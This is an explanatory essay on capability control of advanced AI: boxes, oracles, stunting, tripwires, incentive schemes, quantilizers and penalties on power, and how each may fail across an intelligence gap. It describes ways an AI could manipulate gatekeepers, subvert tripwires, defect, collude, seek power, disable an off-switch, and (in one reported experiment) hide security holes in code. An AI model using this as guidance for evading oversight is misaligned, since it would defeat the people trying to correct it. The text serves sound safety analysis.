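# Capability control and the intelligence gap between overseers and advanced AI systems

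## What capability control is and what the intelligence gap is

Capability control means preventing harm from an AI system by limiting what the system can do. For example, a developer might run a model on a computer with no network connection or delete a dangerous skill from the model. The alternative is motivation selection, or shaping the system's goals so that it would not take a harmful option even if it had one. Both approaches usually involve an overseer, which is a person, a group or another AI system that checks the system's work and can correct or stop it. The problem is that the overseer may be less intelligent than the system it oversees.

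People worried about controlling intelligent machines long before such machines existed. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". In a passage dating from 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

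Good hoped the machine would supply the method of its own control, but somebody would still have to judge whether the method was any good, and the machine would by definition be better at judging that than anyone who checked it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already questioned whether an intelligent machine would be docile, writing in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He compared the wish for an intelligent and obedient machine to the wish for an intelligent and obedient slave, and thought a Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have ruled his owner.

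### Limits on abilities and limits on surroundings

The distinction between capability control and motivation selection comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom starts from the familiar problem of getting an employee to carry out an employer's wishes, and applies it to an AI system and its developer. He argues that developers cannot make sure the system will do what they want by watching how it behaves, so they need methods of capability control or motivation selection.

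Bostrom lists four kinds of capability control. Boxing minimizes the system's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest, much as the prospect of punishment does for people. Stunting limits its faculties or the information it receives. Tripwires are tests hidden from the system, which is shut down if it crosses some boundary. According to a commentary on the chapter from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Bostrom insists that developers put such methods in place early because a superintelligent system may have a decisive advantage over human beings and may then be impossible to constrain.

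Incentive methods fit awkwardly in this list, since a system that cooperates because it benefits from doing so has lost no ability. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a clearer classification. He supposes that an AI system goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. Without changing the system's motives, a developer can either make rogue options fewer or less likely to succeed, or make cooperation more attractive. Bostrom's incentives partly do the latter. The system's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment, so a developer can work on either. To keep a system from emptying a bank account, a developer can leave it ignorant of banking software or withhold the password. Within the environment, Carlsmith distinguishes oversight, like the guards in a prison, from static barriers, like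 the bars.

Carlsmith uses "capability control" more narrowly than Bostrom, to cover only the system's own skills and not restrictions on its environment, such as withholding the password. The wider use is more convenient for asking whether limits hold, since withholding the password and withholding the skill remove the same option. But the distinction starts to matter as systems improve. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at every cognitive task, so a system without those abilities would not be a superintelligence. Its environment can be restricted without contradiction, but the restrictions may fail against what Carlsmith calls superhuman strategies, which are plans that people could not have thought of beforehand or could not recognise as harmful while they unfold. He expects that blocking these would take superhuman help, and he concludes that option control is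 most promising for systems short of superintelligence.

Even where capability control works, it may only delay the problem. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that boxes, stunting and tripwires stall a superintelligence without providing a way to use it fully, which leaves a careful developer vulnerable to a careless one. The guide compares the effect to slowing down AI research, but allows that a constrained system might be nearly as useful as an unconstrained one, or at least useful enough to help people reach a safer position.

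People can stop or correct an AI system in time only if they know in time that something is wrong. Two writers quoted in the same guide assume that they will. The reviewer Brian Clegg asked why people could not pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station, and the writer Kevin Kelly regarded unwelcome decisions by AI as an engineering problem that people would keep correcting. Wiener had already questioned whether people would know in time. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the machines on any day of those six months, but he did not know that he should.

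### Four things the gap may mean

So how useful a switch or a guard is depends on what the overseer can work out. The intelligence gap is the difference in problem-solving ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. Some researchers treat it as a single number. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the Elo rating from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead should take about ten of every eleven points. The overseer and the system each get a rating for the particular oversight task. This rating rises with general ability except at two plateaus, one where the player is too weak to do the task at all and one where more ability no longer improves its performance.

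A rating can show that a system is ahead, but not in what way. *Superintelligence 5* summarises the three kinds of intellect that Bostrom's book distinguishes, which are one that does what a person does but faster, one made up of many smaller intellects working together, and one that manages tasks people cannot manage in practice. We should add a lead in knowledge, which causes much of the trouble with present systems. An overseer can be behind in only one of these four ways, and what would help depends on which one it is.

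The first and most ordinary gap is in knowledge, where the overseer lacks facts that other people have. A patient cannot tell whether a doctor has prescribed the right dose, but a pharmacist can, and so could the patient after enough reading. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes a language model that has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with much that is outdated or debunked. It asks whether a group of people with no medical training could get only sound advice from the model without consulting clinicians or textbooks.

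Oversight can also fail because a machine acts faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. In Wiener's example, a driver may understand that the car is heading for a wall but be unable to brake before it hits. Carlsmith calls this problem oversight latency. Making the machine wait solves it, but gives up the benefit of its speed.

When the problem is volume, each judgement is easy but there are too many to make. A tax inspector can spot a false return in an afternoon but has a million returns and a few hundred afternoons. She can check a sample, but whether that works depends on how many false returns the fraud requires. If she reads one return in a thousand at random, she has about a 63 per cent chance of reading at least one false return when the fraud requires a thousand of them, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance when it requires five. Carlsmith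 makes the same point about AI systems that could do serious harm in a handful of actions. He also regards shortages of time and attention as a less fundamental barrier than the others, at least once developers have AI overseers they can trust, because more computing power then allows more checking.

The remaining sense is reasoning that the overseer could not follow even with unlimited time. A dog taken to the vet can observe every step of the journey, but no number of trips will give it the idea of a vaccine. Whether people could ever be in that position with a machine is disputed. One contributor to the discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* argues that a person with enough paper can carry out, very slowly, any computation that a machine can, so superior reasoning is only superior speed. Wiener likewise thought it possible that people could comprehend "sooner or later"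 the behaviour of any machine they can in principle build.

The argument about paper seems hasty. A clerk who executes a billion steps by hand reproduces the answer but may not learn why it is right, and the overseer has to know whether it is right. Even if the argument succeeds, Wiener went on to say that comprehension might not come within any given number of years or generations, which is too late for someone who has to approve a plan by Friday. The practical test is probably whether the overseer's verdicts improve with more time, more helpers and a library. If they do, the gap was at least partly one of speed, volume or knowledge; otherwise, something else is wrong that extra staff will not fix.

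### Supervising across the gap

Scalable oversight now refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system reliably. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term in a slightly different sense, for the problem of training a system toward goals that are impractical to check often. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The user cares about how happy they would be with the result after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training run, so the developer substitutes a quick check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass it by covering the dirt. One remedy the paper suggests is to give the robot the true, careful evaluation only occasionally and let it learn which quick signals predict the careful one. The robot would then gain nothing by hiding a mess, because that would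 break the link between the user's first impression and the careful evaluation.

The user in this story can tell a clean office from a dirty one, but by 2022 researchers were considering a harder case. Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. With such systems, a few more hours of inspection may not be enough for people to reach a correct verdict. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour at all. More recently, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) models people's true preferences as a function that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. The best-known proposal for scalable oversight is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

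This affects how AI systems are made as well as how finished ones are inspected, because overseers' judgements are used in making them. A language model begins as a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers feed it an enormous quantity of text. The program predicts each next fragment of a word from what came before, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable. Nobody has to rate the predictions, because the text itself supplies the right answers. The model picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but it also picks up the text's errors, because the procedure favours what people are likely to have written, whether or not it is true.

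The model then writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what raters will prefer. The language model generates more answers, and the procedure adjusts its parameters to favour those that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another AI model can take the rater's place, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a proposal to stack such models, each helping to train a more capable successor. The procedure has access only to a verdict on each answer, not to its actual quality. For example, raters who haven't read a long novel may prefer a fluent summary with an invented scene to a clumsy but accurate one. The reward model will then learn to prefer fluency and carry that preference into every later round of training.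 Training therefore reinforces mistakes that raters make consistently. For some tasks, developers can use a program to mark the answers, for example by running tests on computer code, but the model then learns to pass tests that a person had to write.

### What could count as evidence

It is hard to test directly whether any limit holds across a wide intelligence gap, and different kinds of evidence are useful for different things. Arguments about designs can reveal a flaw in a box or a tripwire before anyone builds it, but they rarely show how often a real system would find the flaw. Theorems can cover systems that do not exist yet, but only if those systems meet the theorems' assumptions, which can be demanding. For example, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* objects that earlier work on oversight assumes that AI can solve the hardest instances of very hard problems, when real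 systems more probably succeed by learning patterns in the instances they encounter.

Experiments replace assumptions with measurements, but researchers have mostly had to create the intelligence gap artificially. When Bowman and colleagues wrote, no system broadly exceeded human abilities, so they proposed having non-experts supervise a model with more knowledge than they had, with experts judging the outcome at the end. Such a trial can show that a method works for that task and that size of gap, but it provides little evidence about gaps so large that no expert can judge the outcome.

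In a few fields the gap already exists, without anyone having to create it artificially. The oldest case is draughts, where Wiener reported in 1960 that learning programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He concluded that the programmers no longer had completely effective control over them. Fields like this show what people do when a machine is better than its judges, but everyone can see who won a board game by applying its rules, and most of what people want from AI systems has no such rules.

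## Proposals for limiting a system from outside

Wiener's draughts programs could beat their programmers, but they could only move pieces on a board. Boxing is an attempt to confine a more general system in the same way. IEET's account of Bostrom's chapter divides a typical AI system into an input channel, a processor and an output channel. The output channel might do anything from displaying text to trading shares. A box restricts the channels but not the processor, so in principle the system inside can be as intelligent as its developers can make it. The arguments for boxes and their alternatives rest on reasoning about designs, because nobody has a superintelligence to test them on.

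### Boxes and oracles

A physical box removes the equipment a system could act with, such as robot arms and network connections, and may add a metal enclosure to block radio signals. Bostrom considers this approach simple, but worries that it may have weaknesses its builders don't know about and may make them complacent. For example, many people who would remember to unplug the network cable would not think to block radio signals. The builders have to identify every route by which the system could affect the outside world, and a system that knows more physics than they do may know of routes they missed.

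Boxing a system can work even if its overseers cannot follow its reasoning. They can check that the network cable is unplugged without understanding what the system is computing. However, they cannot check that they have listed every route out, and computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can decide for every program whether running it will cause harm.

A system is also useless unless someone reads its output. Bostrom thinks this makes perfect isolation practically impossible, because the people who handle the questions and answers can be manipulated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts a system's human operators among its means of affecting the world. It adds that confining a system to the internet hardly limits it, since the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. In role-played conversations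 that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002, some people playing the gatekeeper agreed to release a person playing the AI, which is some reason not to assume that gatekeepers will always refuse.

An oracle is a boxed system whose only output is answers to questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in 2012 that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The design is attractive because people decide what to do with each answer. If the oracle proposes a drug, they can test it on cells before giving it to anyone, without knowing how the oracle found it. If it predicts whether a new tax will leave the country better off in fifty years, they have no such test and must decide whether to believe it. An oracle is therefore useful despite a wide intelligence gap when answers are easier to check than to find, but much less useful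 otherwise.

Narrower answers leave less room for manipulation. At the extreme, the system communicates by teletype and may reply only yes or no. Each reply then carries at most one bit of information, so twenty replies are enough to pick one item out of about a million. The items must already be on the questioner's list, so the replies can identify the most promising known compound but cannot describe one that nobody has thought of. A narrow channel also does not ensure that the answers are true. A one-word answer to "Is this plan safe?" is at least as hard to check as a thousand-page answer, because it includes no argument to inspect.

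Another way to check an oracle is to ask several oracles the same question and compare their answers. Suppose three oracles each answer one in ten yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on one question in a thousand. If they learned from the same text and make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong on one in ten. Developers could reduce shared mistakes by using different data and designs. This would be less effective against deliberate agreement, because intelligent systems that want people to accept the same false answer might each work out what the others will say without communicating, and a weaker overseer would see only that the answers match.

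### Stunting and tripwires

Stunting limits the system itself instead of its channels to the outside. A developer could run the system on slow hardware, give it little memory or restrict the data it learns from. Slowing a system to a hundredth of its normal speed gives its overseers a hundred days to examine what it would otherwise have done in one. This is useful when the gap is one of speed or volume, but it doesn't help if the overseers cannot follow the system's reasoning at all.

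Bostrom objects that if developers stunt the system too much, it becomes just another piece of unintelligent software, and if they stunt it too little, it may overcome its handicaps. Withholding data may also fail. Even if a system has read only about peptide chemistry, that data may imply facts that its developers never noticed, or bear on other fields in ways they don't understand. A sufficiently intelligent system might also work out a good deal by deduction alone.

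Despite the dilemma, there may still be a safe and useful middle, because "too weak" and "too strong" may refer to different abilities. A system might become very good at predicting how proteins fold long before it could defeat a competent guard. Bengio and colleagues mention several partial limits, including narrow expertise, a smaller range of actions and planning over only a short period. Researchers have also tried to remove particular skills from trained models. But limiting selected abilities gets harder as the task becomes more general. A system that runs a company needs to understand people, money, computers and long-term plans, which are much the same abilities it would need to evade its overseers.

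Tripwires leave the system's abilities alone until something goes wrong. Bostrom distinguishes three types, which require quite different things of the overseer. Behavioural tripwires are detectors around a box that react to any attempt to communicate through it. The overseer must know which signals to look for, but not why the system sent them. Ability tripwires shut the system down if regular tests find a new skill, unusually fast improvement or a score near some threshold. They depend on the tests to reveal what the system can really do. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as in how it represents its final goals, so the overseer must be able to interpret that processing. They are probably the most informative type and the first that a wide intelligence gap would undermine.

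A sufficiently advanced system might subvert any of the three in an unanticipated way. Bostrom also warns that developers may lose patience with a tripwire that keeps stopping their project. He still thinks tripwires could be useful during development, particularly in combination with other methods. This seems right, since a tripwire only has to catch the system once while it is still too weak to resist.

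A related idea is to make the system stop for inspection after every small gain. For example, a factory's AI could halt whenever it had raised output by 1 per cent, and people would decide whether it should continue. Proponents hope that small steps toward a goal make only small changes to the world. But the best method may change from a harmless one to a harmful one above a certain level of output. If that level falls between two inspections, the system will pass every inspection until the damage is done. The inspectors could also examine the system's next plan, but then they would have to understand it.

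### Incentives and the principal-agent dispute

Incentive methods try to make cooperation the system's best option. Economists study the human version of this task as the principal-agent problem, which Bostrom uses to frame AI control as a whole. A principal hires an agent to act for them, but the agent has different interests and knows things the principal does not. Companies try to reduce the problem by paying managers partly in shares, so that managers gain when the owners do.

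Suppose a buyer hires an agent to find a house. A proper search costs the agent £1,000 worth of effort and has a 90 per cent chance of producing a good house, compared with 50 per cent for a careless search that costs nothing. The buyer receives a surveyor's report on the house but cannot observe the effort. If he could, he would need to pay only £1,000 for it. Instead he offers a bonus if the report is good and nothing otherwise. A proper search raises the agent's chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £2,500 to make up for the effort. The agent then expects to receive £2,250, which is £1,250 more than the effort cost. Economists call this surplus an agency rent.

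Bostrom's most detailed incentive scheme rewards an AI with cryptographic tokens, strings of numbers that mean nothing to people but that the AI values above everything else. People make the tokens in advance and destroy them if the AI tries to seize them. Suppose all the tokens together are worth 100 points to the AI. The next one is worth 99, the one after it is worth 99 per cent of the remaining point, and so on. If cooperation gives the AI at least a 99 per cent chance of each token, it can expect at least 99 points. If defection carries a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token, the AI can expect at most 98.02 points, even if it is then certain to get all the others, so it should cooperate.

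The calculation depends on what the AI believes about its overseers. If it thought that defection carried only a 0.5 per cent risk of losing the next token, defecting could be worth as much as 99.5 points, which is more than cooperation guarantees. The wider the intelligence gap, the easier it may be for the AI to believe that nobody will notice if it defects. Bostrom also worries that the AI might take dangerous precautions if it distrusts the people who hold the tokens or fears that someone else will replace them. He doubts that people could tell whether the results they were rewarding were good for them.

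Bengio and colleagues make a similar objection to any bargain between people and a self-preserving AI. Bargains between people tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. An AI too weak to overpower people may gain from a deal, but it loses its reason to keep the deal once it no longer needs them.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a gradual loss of human control. It argues first that machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue than other goals. For example, someone can use trial and error to find out how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. It also argues that some systems will come to seek influence for themselves and game whatever standard people apply to them, until many automated systems fail together and people cannot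 recover. The economist Robin Hanson, responding to Christiano, thinks that this sort of worry exaggerates the danger of a clever agent.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson took Christiano to be predicting that agency rents would grow until people were worse off than with no AI at all. He found no support for this in the economics of agency. Many things in that literature make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination between agents, but greater intelligence is not one of them. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are still modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer advisers, and suspects the opposite.

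Christiano replied that his scenario needs only ordinary agency rents. AI systems could collect them for years while people also grew richer, much as one country can benefit from trade with a rising rival. People would lose influence relative to the AI systems, and could lose much more if a conflict followed. A principal-agent model can estimate what an agent earns, but it usually leaves out what the agent does with the earnings, such as an employee using ordinary wages to buy a gun and shoot his employer.

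The literature's perfectly rational agents are also weak grounds for reassurance, because its principals are usually perfectly rational too. A search that included questions to several contract theorists found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. One of the theorists, Takuro Yamashita, explained that most questions economists ask do not call for such a model. So economists have not found that cleverer agents are more dangerous, but they have hardly studied agents who are cleverer than the people who hire them.

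The standard models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. If the house-hunter can bribe the surveyor for £100 and have a 95 per cent chance of a good report on a bad house, the same £2,500 bonus is worth £2,275 to the agent after the bribe, compared with £1,250 for honest work, so the buyer has unknowingly offered more for fraud than for searching. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the general problem to that of contracts, which usually, and perhaps necessarily, fail to specify what people should do in every situation. The economist Daniel Garrett thought that such an oversight would be easy to model but that the conclusion would follow too directly to be interesting. Hanson answered that real principals overlook things all the time, so if this caused large failures that the standard models missed, economists would have had good reason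 to study it. He thinks those who expect AI to be different should show why.

Hanson's example of a monarch reveals another assumption, that someone will enforce the agreement. Edward V of England was twelve when he came to the throne in 1483, and his protector, Richard, took it from him within months. Such cases show that an adviser can ruin a ruler when no court is strong enough to stop him. But advisers have also overthrown plenty of adults, so these cases don't show that the ruler's youth was to blame. Testing that would require comparing how often advisers overthrew child and adult rulers. People might stop using AI systems that broke their agreements, but only if they noticed in time.

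Hanson seems right that intelligence alone does not turn a useful agent into a disaster, but his evidence is much weaker for an agent that no institution can punish and that has options its principal has never imagined. More recent work still uses the principal-agent framework. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue goals of their own, and finds that economists had already defined some of the behaviour that AI researchers have recently named. These definitions help describe the problem, but an overseer cannot tell from them how large the losses will be.

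### Systems limited by kind

Some researchers would avoid building a general agent. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that very advanced AI could instead take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design computer chips, and a third could develop new services. Any of them might be far better than people at its task, but none would need a long-term goal for the world. The overseers would still have to judge the services' results and how people combine them. This is easier when each task is clearly specified, and it may be quite hard when the harm comes from the combination.

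Bengio and colleagues propose a single system that understands the world without trying to change it. They divide agency into intelligence, the range of actions available and the pursuit of goals. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but unable to act. Their Scientist AI would have great intelligence, a very limited range of actions and no goals. Its two parts are a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The inference machine keeps no memory from one question to the next.

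The design treats what people write as evidence but does not assume that it is true. If the training text contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system has to explain why someone wrote it, and the sentence's truth is only one possible explanation. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. An honest forecast could still change the event it describes, as a published election forecast might. To avoid this, the system can estimate what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence.

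Overseers could be less intelligent than such a system, but they would need grounds for trusting its probabilities. The guarantee applies only to the perfect solution. Bengio and colleagues say a real neural network would only approximate that solution, though they expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. Overseers could check the system's forecasts on questions that are soon settled, but they may learn little from this about its accuracy on questions nobody can check.

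A user could also easily make a system without goals part of an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. Bengio and colleagues propose using another Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm and block it if that probability is too high. The guardrail could also check the actions of ordinary AI agents. The proposal requires it to be at least as capable as the system it guards, so people would be relying on one system more capable than themselves to restrain another.

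A guardrail's risk threshold should also account for how many actions an agent takes. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each has just under a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a guardrail that approves them all will allow about one harmful action a day on average. A lower threshold would prevent more harm but block more useful work, and customers may prefer a product that interrupts them less often.

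Customers may not want a system that only answers questions or estimates probabilities. Someone planning a holiday usually wants the flights booked as well. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how the companies that pioneered language models have since built agents that navigate the internet and work as personal assistants and virtual coworkers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that commercial and military competition favours such autonomy, and that technical safeguards will not be enough without laws and international agreements. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits for agents if safer systems already provide many of the same benefits. Developers might restrict the release of agents in the meantime, but a company that sells only advice will still have to compete with companies that sell agents.

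## Designs for systems that restrain their own growth

A box or a tripwire has to work against a system that may be trying to get past it. Some researchers have instead tried to design systems that would leave most of the available power alone even if nobody stopped them.

Designers of such systems have to answer an argument that most systems would instead try to grow. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, protect itself and improve its own abilities. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. For example, a machine that makes paper clips and a machine that looks for cancer drugs could both use more money and more computers. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument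 about self-improvement, saying that whatever you want, you can probably achieve more of it by becoming smarter.

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument assumes an agent that always takes the action that best serves its goals. A designer might build an agent that doesn't always do this, or one that does but is penalized for every gain in power. Omohundro and Bostrom may also have underestimated how dangerous self-improvement would be to the system doing it.

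### Satisficers and quantilizers

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A maximizer that trades shares picks the plan with the highest expected profit, even if the plan crashes the market. A satisficer with a target of £1 million accepts any plan with an expected profit of at least that much.

The target only rules out plans that achieve too little. Crashing the market also makes £1 million, and the definition doesn't favour a less disruptive plan. The satisficer could even build a maximizer to do the trading, which may be one of the easier ways to reach the target. A modest goal can also lead to extreme behaviour if the system tries to be certain of meeting it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) gives the example of an AI that has to clean the dust from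 exactly one room. It might take apart everything in the room to find the last speck, then use a large share of the world's resources to keep checking its work.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a more careful design by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, an institute that studies the control of advanced AI. Her quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions instead of taking the single best one. The designer starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person in the same position would take it. The system ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and chooses among them in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 0.01, it chooses from the top 1 per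 cent.

This procedure can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any harm whose cost is never negative, it follows that

$$\text{expected cost of the quantilizer} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected cost of the base distribution}.$$

Suppose that one in a million of a human trader's actions would cause a disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates the trader would cause a disaster with at most one in ten thousand of its actions. The rate would be that high only if all the disastrous actions ranked in the top 1 per cent, which they might if crashing the market is profitable. A maximizer in the same position could choose a disastrous action every time.

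Overseers only need grounds for trusting the base distribution. They do not need to understand why the system prefers one action to another, and the designer does not need to know which actions are disastrous. The design also addresses the objection about building a maximizer. Human traders almost never build superintelligent machines or seize power stations, so a system that imitates them with q = 0.01 will rarely do so either. Taylor proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this sense.

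A quantilizer's safety limits how inventive it can be. Choosing from the top 1 per cent of plans is roughly like letting a person make a hundred attempts and keeping one of the best. If people would come up with a brilliant plan only once in a billion attempts, the system must choose from about the top billionth of plans to find it reliably. The safety guarantee then allows a disaster to become a billion times as likely, which makes it useless for all but the rarest disasters. The quantilizer is therefore most reassuring when it is only somewhat better than the people it imitates.

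A quantilizer also behaves poorly over repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, and a person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking each one. If the steps are independent, a person takes all three once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 might take each with a probability of one in ten, and all three once in a thousand attempts. Each step becomes a hundred times as likely, which makes the disaster a million times as likely. The designer could instead apply the rule once to whole plans, but a trustworthy distribution over whole plans is harder to obtain.

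A quantilizer's safety depends on the base distribution of ordinary actions it samples from. If one in a hundred ordinary actions is disastrous, the guarantee for q = 0.01 allows every action the quantilizer takes to be disastrous. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its general analysis of power-seeking, using a base distribution in which every option is equally likely. If nine out of ten options require the system to stay switched on, a system that treats them all alike will usually stay switched on. Choosing from the top fraction therefore restrains a system only if the people it imitates act with restraint.

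Nobody has shown how to train a powerful system to be a quantilizer, which Forethought, a research organisation, calls an open problem in a discussion on its newsletter. A developer can get a rough substitute by having a language model write a hundred answers and keeping the one that scores best. No answer becomes more than a hundred times as likely as before, so a similar guarantee holds. But the base distribution is then the model's own behaviour, which people may have no particular reason to trust.

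### Making power expensive

Attainable utility preservation keeps the maximizer but changes what it maximizes. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The designer gives the agent several side goals and measures how much of each it could achieve after an action, compared with after doing nothing. The agent pays a penalty for any difference. In one version, the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

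$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}.$$

Here *R* is the ordinary reward, *a*₀ is doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on side goal *i* from then on. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose a factory robot has three side goals and could achieve 10 points on each if it did nothing. Buying every warehouse in town would raise that to 40 points on each. The changes add up to 90, which the formula divides by 30 to give a penalty of 3. If λ is 1 and the purchase would earn the factory 7 points, it is worth 4 after the penalty. An ordinary day's work that earns 5 points and doesn't change what the robot could achieve on its side goals is better. The formula penalises losses as well as gains, so the robot would also have a reason not to break the machinery.

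Turner and his colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, which are small simulations resembling board games. In one, an ordinary agent took a short route that got a box stuck in a corner, while the penalised agent took a route that kept the box movable. In another, only the ordinary agent disabled its off-switch. The researchers generated the side goals at random, so they did not have to list what people cared about. This probably worked because a stuck box or a disabled off-switch changes how well an agent can pursue many goals.

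Stuart Armstrong, who also studied oracles, pointed out that the penalty covers only what the agent itself can achieve, so the agent might build a second machine that serves its main goal while its own abilities stay the same. The penalty also depends on accurate estimates of what the agent could achieve on each side goal. A program can calculate these exactly for a small grid, but the overseers of a very capable system would probably have to rely on the system's own estimates.

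Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the method to language-model agents. They replace the side goals with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller models. The more the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for a safe default, the larger the penalty. They also adjust λ as the agent works, raising it after a harmful action and lowering it after a harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a target the user chooses. Their theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided the default is always harmless and the penalty is never zero for any other action.

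They tested this on 300 real software bugs. For each bug, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three repairs with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security hole in the most thorough repair. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each repair after seeing only four random files from the project. The default was the repair with the least effort, which never contained a deliberate security hole but fixed only 12 per cent of the bugs. Always choosing the most thorough repair fixed 29 per cent but introduced a deliberate hole in 55 per cent of cases. With a target of 5 per cent, the method introduced holes in 5.0 per cent of cases and fixed 14.3 per cent of the bugs. With a target of 25 per cent, it introduced holes in 21.0 per cent of cases and fixed 19.7 per cent of the bugs.

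Overman and Bayati conclude that weaker overseers can constrain a stronger agent, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. A developer who ignored them and chose at random, taking the most thorough repair 38 per cent of the time and the default otherwise, would introduce holes in about 21 per cent of cases and fix about 18.5 per cent of the bugs, only about one percentage point fewer than the method did. The rate of holes stayed near its target because the controller learned after every choice whether the repair contained one. The researchers knew this because they had requested the holes, but overseers across a wide intelligence gap would not know.

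The results were better in a text adventure with moral choices. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent, with no loss of reward. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls an average and is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. Because the controller becomes more careful after each disaster, it would not help much if the first one were irreversible.

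### Leaving the agent to ask

These designs determine how cautiously the agent acts. An agent could also recognise when to hand the decision to someone else. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a person. At each step, the agent chooses to act or ask, and the person chooses to trust or oversee it. The person can change the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. If the agent acts without asking, nobody can stop it, so safety depends on its willingness to ask.

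The main theorem is that if the agent benefits from switching from asking to acting, the switch cannot harm the person. The theorem assumes two conditions. The first is that a single shared quantity records what either the agent or the person gains by changing their own behaviour. The second is that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to satisfy both is to give the agent and the person the same reward, in which case the theorem is almost obvious. Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as requirements for designers to meet. However, giving an agent a reward during training does not ensure that it ends up pursuing the same goal as the person.

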